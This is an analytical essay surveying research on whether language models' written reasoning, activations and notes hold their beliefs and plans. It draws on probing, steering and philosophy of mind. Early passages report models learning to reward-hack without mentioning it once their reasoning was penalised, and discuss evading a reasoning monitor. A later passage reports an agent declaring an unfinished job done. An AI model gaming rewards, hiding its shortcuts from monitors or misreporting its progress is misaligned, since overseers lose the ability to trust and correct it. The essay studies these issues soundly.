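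Twenty solutions are a small sample, but this is good evidence of causal influence. The replacements are also sentences the model might have written itself, which is an advantage over editing by hand. The result is weaker evidence of designation, since a plan could change the final answer without being carried out. The altered carries in Zhu and colleagues' multiplications are more specific evidence, because the model often gave exactly the wrong product that the altered carry implied.

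Kambhampati and colleagues cite *Thought Anchors* as an example of the research they exempt. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a sentence can affect a model's output without giving a reliable account of how the model works.

### Whether the model and the reader share a meaning

Some of the evidence against shared meaning concerns how easy the steps are to read, but a text can be tedious or bilingual and still mean the same to the model as to a patient bilingual reader. Kambhampati's group found that R1's long, meandering traces were the most useful for training other models, although people rated them the hardest to follow. DeepSeek's earlier version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and according to Kambhampati and colleagues, retraining it on tidy English made its answers less accurate.

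A more direct test would be to reword the steps. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) argues that a model's apparent logic consists of regularities learned from its training text, and that nothing in training enforces logical rules. Højer proposes measuring how much a model's next-token probabilities shift when the text is reworded without changing its logic. For example, if the probability of "1692" falls from 0.95 to 0.75 and the difference goes to other tokens, the shift is 0.20.

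Testing whether a model uses the meaning of its written steps requires changing their meaning as well as their wording, because a model that ignored the steps would also be unaffected by rewording. If the steps mean the same thing to the model as to the reader, replacing "282" with "two hundred and eighty-two" should make little difference, while replacing it with "292" should change the sum to match.

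If a model can't solve a task without writing, there is some reason to expect it to use words with the same meanings that readers give them. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues found that when a task required models to reason in writing, the models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning. A model could evade the monitor by writing in a private code, but it would first have to learn one.

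Training can also change how much a model discloses. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of getting the reward without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

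The run was small and not part of any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

The model could therefore learn to take shortcuts without writing about them. This doesn't show that the earlier mentions had no effect, because training changed the network as well as the text, and the changed network may no longer need them. The model may also have begun to describe some shortcuts in words that the researchers didn't count.

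An unmentioned shortcut is a serious failure for someone who relies on the text to catch misbehavior. It matters less under Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol system, which doesn't require the system's expressions to record everything that affects its behavior. A model could leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning while the numbers and instructions it did write still determined its next steps.

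## Where the system's beliefs are held

Suppose a model has to find a key. The question says that Ann always locks the drawer when the key is inside, that the drawer is open, and that Ann left a note. The model writes:

```
1  Ann's note says, "The key is in the drawer."
2  Suppose the key is in the drawer.
3  Then the drawer is locked.
4  But the drawer is open.
5  So the key is not in the drawer.
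```

What the model believes at each line depends on what we count as the believer, which could be the network, the conversation, the written text or the agent as a whole. A reader would say that the model believes line 5 but not line 2. But the network may have worked out the answer before it wrote anything, in which case line 5 only records a belief it already had. And if the model wrote line 5 and then looked for the key in the drawer, we would doubt that it believed line 5 at all.

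### Beliefs in the network

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) argues that a language model's activations can represent the world truly or falsely. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) places a network's active beliefs in its activations and its standing beliefs, like those a person has while asleep, in its weights. In the example, the activations would hold the belief that this drawer is open, and the weights would hold the belief that keys open locks.

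Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions on representation from different philosophical theories, and argue that language models meet all of them:

- The internal state carries information about the world.
- It affects what the system does.
- Its effects resemble ordinary reasoning.
- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
- A selective process, such as evolution or training, produced it.

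Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's activations as input, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This alone could mean that the probes had learned to work out the board from a record of the moves. But when the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the network's moves changed to suit that board. Chalmers describes a 2021 experiment closer to the example of the key, in which probes could tell from a network's activations whether a chest in a story contained a key.

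However, a network can represent something without believing it. To get from line 2 to line 3, the network probably has to represent the key as being in the drawer, but it is only supposing this. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore also require stable dispositions to act, meaning that goals and beliefs best explain what the system does. They find the behavior of language models in games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence of such dispositions.

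Attempts to edit beliefs in the weights have had mixed results. In 2022 researchers changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone with that belief would. But the edit had changed something narrower than a person's belief about where the tower is. When the model had to complete "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower".

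### Beliefs in the conversation

The same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once. In one, the system may believe that the key is in the drawer, and in another that it is on a shelf, and neither conversation affects the other. If the network held both beliefs, it would constantly contradict itself with no effect on its behavior.

In the abstract for the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of one conversation. He compares this to the TV series *Severance*, in which a person has separate memories at work and at home. The entity has quasi-beliefs, meaning that we can interpret its behavior as a believer's, whether or not it has a mind. Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether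 quasi-beliefs are actual beliefs. That may be so, but we can ask where a quasi-belief is held without first deciding whether it is an actual belief.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) say that the believer is the character the user seems to be talking to. They are replying to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who calls this character an illusion. Birch points out that computers in different cities may produce successive replies, with only a transcript to connect them. Keeling and Street answer that the character's mental states arise between the user and the model, and that the character was never inside any of the computers. These states "are recorded in the conversation context", so another copy of the model can continue from them.

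Their test for whether the character exists comes from Dennett. A pattern is real if describing it lets us predict events more efficiently than a complete description of the parts would. The volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away* fails this test, because attributing moods to it doesn't help us predict anything. A queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons fails too, because the mind of the person playing her already explains what she does.

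A model's character therefore passes the test only if the network is not itself a mind playing that character. Keeling and Street argue that it is not, partly because models trained for chat behave much like models without that training when they are outside a dialogue, in ways that psychology does not help to explain. This is the weakest step in their argument, since a network could have beliefs that affect its behavior only in some settings.

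Their account also fits a model's answers better than its written reasoning. The character emerges from an exchange, but the user often doesn't see the chain of thought and can't respond to line 5 if it stays hidden. Chalmers's memory thread could more easily include hidden text.

### Beliefs in the written text

In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a line in a notebook can be a belief. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks in his notebook, reads that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address. Clark and Chalmers say that both of them believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before they retrieved the address, because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga.

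Otto's use of his notebook supports counting its entries among his beliefs. He always has it with him and uses it routinely, he can find the information easily, he trusts it without checking, and he endorsed the entries in the past.

Line 5 has most of these features. The model wrote it as a conclusion, and every later pass can read it while it stays in the context window. It is less clear whether the model relies on it without checking, because models often recheck their work. Line 2 is just as easy to read, but the model never endorsed it, so on this account it can't be a belief, while line 5 can.

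A note in an agent's memory file is closer to Otto's notebook, because it remains after the conversation ends. But it counts as a belief only if the agent reads it and acts on it, and Fan and Lan found that stored text may not determine what a language agent does. Otto would also still have many beliefs and wishes without his notebook, while a model that loses its text keeps only what it learned in training, which is the same in every conversation.

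### Beliefs without a location

At Newell's knowledge level, knowledge belongs to the whole agent. The agent knows that the key is not in the drawer if having this knowledge explains why it searches elsewhere, tells the user to search elsewhere and refuses to bet that the key is in the drawer.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well such explanations predict what models do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, the models answered three questions about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of the answers and used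 it to predict the others.

For the strongest models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, a single stated probability was enough to achieve over 90% of the improvement over guessing. Weaker models were less consistent. For example, they often needed to be more confident before acting when the same decision was presented as a bet.

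A degree of belief can therefore summarize a model's behavior even if no one has found where the model holds it. But these were single decisions, and a long task gives an agent more chances to act inconsistently with its statements.

### Assertions, suppositions and quotations

In Fodor's theory, to believe that the key is in the drawer is to stand in a certain relation to an inner sentence with that meaning. To suppose that the key is in the drawer is to stand in a different relation to the same sentence. Philosophers often picture these relations as boxes in the mind, one for beliefs, one for desires and so on. A sentence is in the belief box because of how the mind uses it, for instance as a premise when deciding what to do.

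A chain of thought puts assertions, suppositions and quotations in the same string. Phrases such as "suppose" and "Ann's note says" can mark which is which, but they often have to apply to more than one sentence. Line 3 depends on the supposition in line 2, but only the word "then" shows this. A logic textbook might show the dependence by indenting every line from the supposition to the contradiction.

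These markers matter only if later passes respond to them. To test this, we could change line 2 to "I looked, and the key is in the drawer". The drawer is still open, so the contradiction remains, but now the model should conclude that Ann forgot to lock it. If the model still writes line 5, it isn't responding to the difference between supposing something and having seen it.

Models sometimes misread words about belief. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested nine models with 18 expressions about belief and found that a model asked to confirm what a user believes may instead check whether the belief is true. An instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 51% to 88%, so most of the errors came from misunderstanding the task rather than from an inability to separate belief from fact.

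The philosopher G. E. Moore discovered another way to tell assertions from suppositions. In 1942 he observed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. People who suppose something don't, so "Suppose the key is in the drawer, though I don't believe it is" makes sense.

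In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues published the first test of Moore's paradox on language models in *Assertion and Belief*. Twelve models judged remarks by an imaginary speaker, Robin, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Overall, the models found these remarks less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. In another version, Robin read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then expressed disbelief. This raised acceptance by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and 40 points when they did not. It had much less effect on other sentences, so the models were responding to what Robin was doing with the words.

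The models were less consistent about why the remark is odd. Zheng and colleagues asked them what Robin would say in various states of mind, and separately which states of mind could lead to a given remark. Suppose Robin has evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes that it isn't. Most of the models answered that she would say it was unsafe, and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when given that remark, many of them answered that it could come from someone with the same evidence and belief as Robin.

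Written reasoning made such mismatches more common. Moore's name appeared in more than 89% of the reasoning traces from the Qwen models and Claude Haiku, which suggests that the models were recalling a rule about Moore's paradox instead of reasoning about Robin.

These experiments concern Robin's assertions, not the models' own. They show that models know how assertion and belief are connected, but not that a model believes what it asserts in its own chain of thought. Some lines that look like assertions may not be. A model can write "The key is in the drawer" to see what follows from it, and take it back two lines later.

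### Following a belief along a chain

In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) tried to track a model's beliefs by cutting its reasoning short on logical problems and asking how confident it was. But the question becomes part of the text, and may produce a judgment the model would not otherwise have made. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead treat the probabilities of a model's direct answers as its beliefs, and study how these affect the reasoning it writes.

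In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on multiple-choice questions. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations, made the model answer early, and had another language model judge whether the text so far had settled on an answer. They mainly studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B.

On questions that mostly require recall, the probes and early answers often revealed the final answer long before the text did. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence from the first step, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the text improved at almost the same rate for R1, but there was still a gap between them for GPT-OSS.

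Written changes of mind were usually genuine. On the recall questions, R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization about twice as often per step when the probe was not highly confident throughout. But it is not clear whether the written change or the shift in the probe comes first. R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift on these questions, while GPT-OSS's seemed to come before it. Boppana and colleagues warn that these patterns depend heavily on how they defined a shift and how many steps they looked at.

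A probe may predict the model's final answer without detecting a belief, just as we can often predict what a friend will order in a restaurant before the friend has thought about it. Early answers are better evidence of belief because the model itself gives them.

Methods of reading activations can also give different results. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into token probabilities as if it were the last layer. Another method, Patchscopes, agreed with the logit lens at only about three-quarters of the steps on whether the model had committed to an answer.

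Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's belief depends on the reasoning it writes. They had two models reason about each case five times and asked for a probability several times after each attempt. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the five pieces of reasoning. The weights and the question were the same every time, so the weights alone cannot hold these beliefs. But answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers given after another, which suggests much of the belief was common to all the attempts.

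Chalmers would like a "thought log" that lists what an AI system believes, wants and intends over time. Written reasoning has one advantage over probes for this purpose, because it is already in sentences and sometimes includes the attitude, such as supposing. A probe for "the key is in the drawer" might respond to line 2 without showing that the model was only supposing it. But Chalmers warns that written reasoning is often inaccurate about what happens inside a model and probably leaves out important beliefs and goals.

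### When the text and the probes disagree

Suppose the model has written line 5, but a probe indicates that its activations still represent the key as being in the drawer. The four accounts of belief explain this differently:

| Where beliefs are held | What the disagreement means | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| In the network | Line 5 misreports the belief | The model looks in the drawer |
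| In the conversation | The probe has found something other than the character's belief | The conversation goes on as if the key were elsewhere, even if another copy of the model takes over |
| In the written text | Line 5 is the belief, if the model relies on it | The model looks elsewhere until someone removes or changes line 5 |
| In no particular place | Neither the text nor the probe settles the question | A single belief explains most of the agent's choices, or it has no definite belief |

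These predictions are hard to test because a running model reads its earlier text through the activations stored in the key-value cache. If someone changed line 5 on the screen but kept the old cache, the model would continue as if the line had not changed. An experiment therefore has to control the text and the activations separately.

*Post-hoc Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2026) combines probes, applied before the model starts writing, with activation steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction while the model runs. Researchers could adapt this method to the key:

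1. A tool tells the model that the key is on a high shelf. The model writes this down, and the scaffold deletes the tool's message, so that only the model's note contains the information.
2. The researchers steer the activations until the probe indicates that the key is in the drawer, without changing the note.
3. The model chooses where to look, what to tell the user, which bet to accept and whether to fetch a ladder.
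4. The researchers stop steering, rebuild the cache from the text and offer the same choices.
5. They give the text to a different model, and finally repeat the test with the note deleted.

The test includes a ladder because steering might only make the word "drawer" more likely. A model that believes the key is in the drawer should also see no need for a ladder. Using an invented key also helps because there is no problem to solve. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* that tests with right answers confound consistent beliefs with the ability to solve problems.

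If the model makes all its choices during steering as if the key were in the drawer, the activations hold the belief at that moment. If it goes back to choosing the shelf after the cache is rebuilt, the text preserves the belief over time. If a different model also chooses the shelf, the belief can outlast the network that first held it, as Keeling and Street would expect. If the model can only guess once the note is deleted, the note served the same function as Otto's notebook.

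The model might also make conflicting choices during steering, such as opening the drawer but fetching a ladder. In that case no single belief would explain its behavior, and a description at the knowledge level would fail until the steering stopped.

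## Where the system's plans are held

An agent that believes the key is on a high shelf still has to decide how to get it down. It could fetch a ladder or ask Ann to reach for it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that such a decision is more than a belief combined with a desire. It gives the agent a plan, which has three effects:

- It settles a choice. An agent that plans to fetch the ladder stops comparing the ladder with asking Ann, and starts working out where the ladder is.
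- It persists. The agent doesn't reopen the question at every step, although it may do so if it learns that the ladder is broken.
- It rules out conflicting options. The agent won't agree to lend the ladder to a neighbor for the afternoon.

Bratman thought people need plans because they have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate what they do now with what they and others will do later. Plans are also partial, so someone can decide on the ladder now and leave the details for later.

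Different parts of the system could hold a plan, depending on whether it has to last for a few words, one chain of thought or days of work.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of a plan in the activations comes from poetry. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know whether the model chose "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the second line.

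Researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's internal computation using features that each respond to something recognizable, such as a word or a sound. They then traced which features made others more active. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line of the poem. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable, setting up the comparison with a rabbit.

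When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also made the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme, by adding a "green" feature at the line break, but adding it at other tokens had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the word whose features they had added, "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

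These features meet two of Bratman's conditions fairly well. They persist for the length of a line, because later passes can read the activations at the line break, and they make words that fit the planned ending more likely. It is less clear that they settle a choice, since "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, which looks more like a set of candidates than a decision.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activations between lines ending in one rhyme sound and lines ending in another, and added a multiple of it at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

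The researchers also tested whether the middle of a line prepares for its ending. After a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it toward words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then removed the first line and the last word of such couplets and had each model fill in the missing word. All the models restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line had led toward it.

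Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more cautious. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it to produce a specific later word or concept, and also causes it to produce earlier words that suit that word or concept. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters met this standard over a very short distance. After "Someone who handles financial records is", its features for "accountant" made it write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme early but seldom chose the words before it to lead up to it.

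Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. A model that can attend to "wing" while writing every word may end up with a rhyme without having selected "sing" in advance.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models look back in this way. They gave a model a first line ending in "fright", but replaced the activations at one position with those from the same line ending in "fear". The text stayed the same. A model that uses a rhyme stored at the line break should follow a change made there, while one that goes back to the rhyme word should ignore it. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the substituted word, over five pairs of lines with 20 completions each:

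| Model | Activations replaced at the last word | Activations replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used a rhyme stored at the line break. Probes also detected the rhyme there in the large Qwen and Llama models, but those models used the information at the rhyme word instead. As Ma and Rui point out, an inserted vector can influence a model even at a position it doesn't normally use. But in Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activations at the rhyme word stopped having an effect around layer 30, just as replacing them at the line break began to have one. This suggests that the model normally moves information about the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break.

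Even the rhyme Gemma has stored depends on the text. The text is the complete state, so if someone deleted the cache, the model could compute the same rhyme again from the first line.

### Plans in tic-tac-toe traces

A model can also write its plan down in a chain of thought. Bogdan and colleagues' experiments with replaced sentences showed that such plans can matter. But a model can write a nonsensical plan and still make a good decision.

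Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train three small models to play tic-tac-toe. The models wrote some reasoning and then a move. The game has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can work out the best moves in all of them. The strongest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, chose a best move about 76% of the time after training, up from 8%.

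In one position, it was playing X:

```
.  O  X
X  .  X
O  .  O
```

The model chose the center, which wins by completing the middle row. But in its reasoning it claimed a win along the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right, where O already holds a corner.

In another position, it was playing O and wrote a plan several moves long:

```
O  O  X
X  X  .
.  O  X
```

The plan was for O to take the empty square in the middle row, force X to block in the center, and then win. But X already held the center. Nagar and Tan correctly count the move as optimal, but this means little because O loses on the next turn whichever of the two empty squares it takes. The first position is better evidence that a good move can follow bad reasoning.

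Before the strongest model began to write, probes of its activations could detect perfectly whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They were much worse at detecting the strategic situation, such as whether the player had to block. Training made the model play far better, but the probes' score on the strategic situation barely changed, going from 0.69 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

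To find where the model chooses a move, Nagar and Tan made 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. At the point where the model gives its answer, they replaced its activations with those from the other board. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model played the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 when they changed nothing. When the activations came from an unrelated board, the model played that board's move in only 12 cases. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

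Nagar and Tan conclude that the model relies on cues in the prompt instead of searching ahead, and that the internal evidence, not the trace, settles the question. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second is too strong. The probes read the activations before the trace began, so they would miss a plan that formed during the writing, as Nagar and Tan acknowledge. Layer 25 is also close to the output. The replacement shows that the model has chosen its move by that layer, but not whether the written plan helped it choose.

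A plan based on a false picture of the board is still a plan if it determines the model's move. One could test whether it does by changing the square named in the trace and checking whether the model's answer changes to match.

Tic-tac-toe also shows why consistent behavior is weak evidence of a stored plan. The best move depends only on the current board, so a player can seem to follow a strategy for a whole game while choosing each move from scratch. The strongest model was trained only on single moves, but in complete games 77% of its moves were optimal, and it drew all 16 of its games against a fast version of a commercial model.

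### Task lists and notes

Agents now work on much longer tasks. Public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and these skills are becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. On a long project, an agent's notes, code and error messages can outgrow its context window.

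When that happens, the scaffold usually has the model summarize its work and starts again from the summary and whatever files the agent reads. The earlier activations are gone, including anything like Gemma's stored rhyme. The weights still hold general habits, such as testing code after changing it, but not the decisions from this project. A decision therefore lasts only if the surviving text or files record it, or if the model would make it again.

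In June 2025, Anthropic described a research agent that saves its plan to external memory at the start, because the scaffold cuts off the context at 200,000 tokens. The next month, the company Manus described an agent that keeps a to-do file and rewrites it as it works. Rewriting the file repeats the goals at the end of the text, where the model is less likely to overlook them, because a written plan can lose its influence long before it leaves the context window.

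In November 2025 Anthropic's engineers described what went wrong when an agent had to build a large web application over many sessions without a detailed list. It tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. In later sessions, it sometimes saw that much of the application existed and declared the job finished.

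To solve this, the engineers had the first session write a file of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. Later sessions worked on one feature at a time and changed its mark once it passed. The agent also kept progress notes and a history of its changes to the code. The engineers strongly warned the model in its instructions not to delete or rewrite items on the list. They stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document.

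The list served partly as a plan in Bratman's sense, since it defined what counted as finished and ruled out stopping early. But the agent could have rewritten the whole list in one step, so it persisted partly because of the engineers' instructions and choice of format.

These are developers' accounts, not controlled experiments. Anthropic's engineers changed several things at once, so the improvement may not have come mainly from the list. Newer models may also depend less on such lists.

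### Telling a stored plan from a rebuilt one

A sceptic can reply that the model makes the same plan in every session because it reads the same task and the same half-finished work. The list would then be a cue for planning, not the plan itself. This is surely right in many cases. A model that finds nine working features and one broken one will probably fix the broken one with or without a note.

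The reply works less well when the task leaves a choice open. Suppose an agent has to file 200 letters by date or by sender. Both methods are equally good, but a mixture would be useless. The task doesn't determine which method the agent picks, so a new session may pick the other one.

A note such as "file by sender" can record a choice while the network works out the steps in each session. The sceptic could still object that the model has to interpret the note and work out those steps again, but plans in Bratman's sense are partial. A person who has decided to file by sender hasn't decided which letter to pick up first.

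Researchers could test this with the letters:

1. The agent chooses a method and writes it in a note. The researchers stop it before it files anything.
2. They clear the context and start new sessions from the task and the note.
3. They repeat this with the note deleted, and again with the note changed to the other method.
4. They repeat it with the original note, but also mention a third method that is slightly better than the other two.

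The third step needs a baseline, because a new choice can match the old one by luck. If a model without a note chooses "by date" with probability *p*, two independent choices agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

This probability is 0.52 when *p* is 0.6, but about 0.91 when *p* is 0.95. A model with a strong preference would therefore seem to have kept its plan even if it made a new one every time. Researchers should use choices on which the model is almost evenly divided and sample tokens at random, because greedy decoding would normally produce the same choice from the same text every time.

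If agreement falls to the baseline without the note, and the agent follows the note after someone changes it, the note held the choice. If agreement stays well above the baseline without the note, some other surviving text, such as the name of an empty folder, must have held the choice. If agreement is at the baseline with or without the note, the agent is making a new plan each time.

The last step tests persistence. An agent that treats the note as a plan should usually keep to its method when the alternative is only slightly better, and reconsider when it is much better. An agent that treats the note as a suggestion will switch even for a small advantage.
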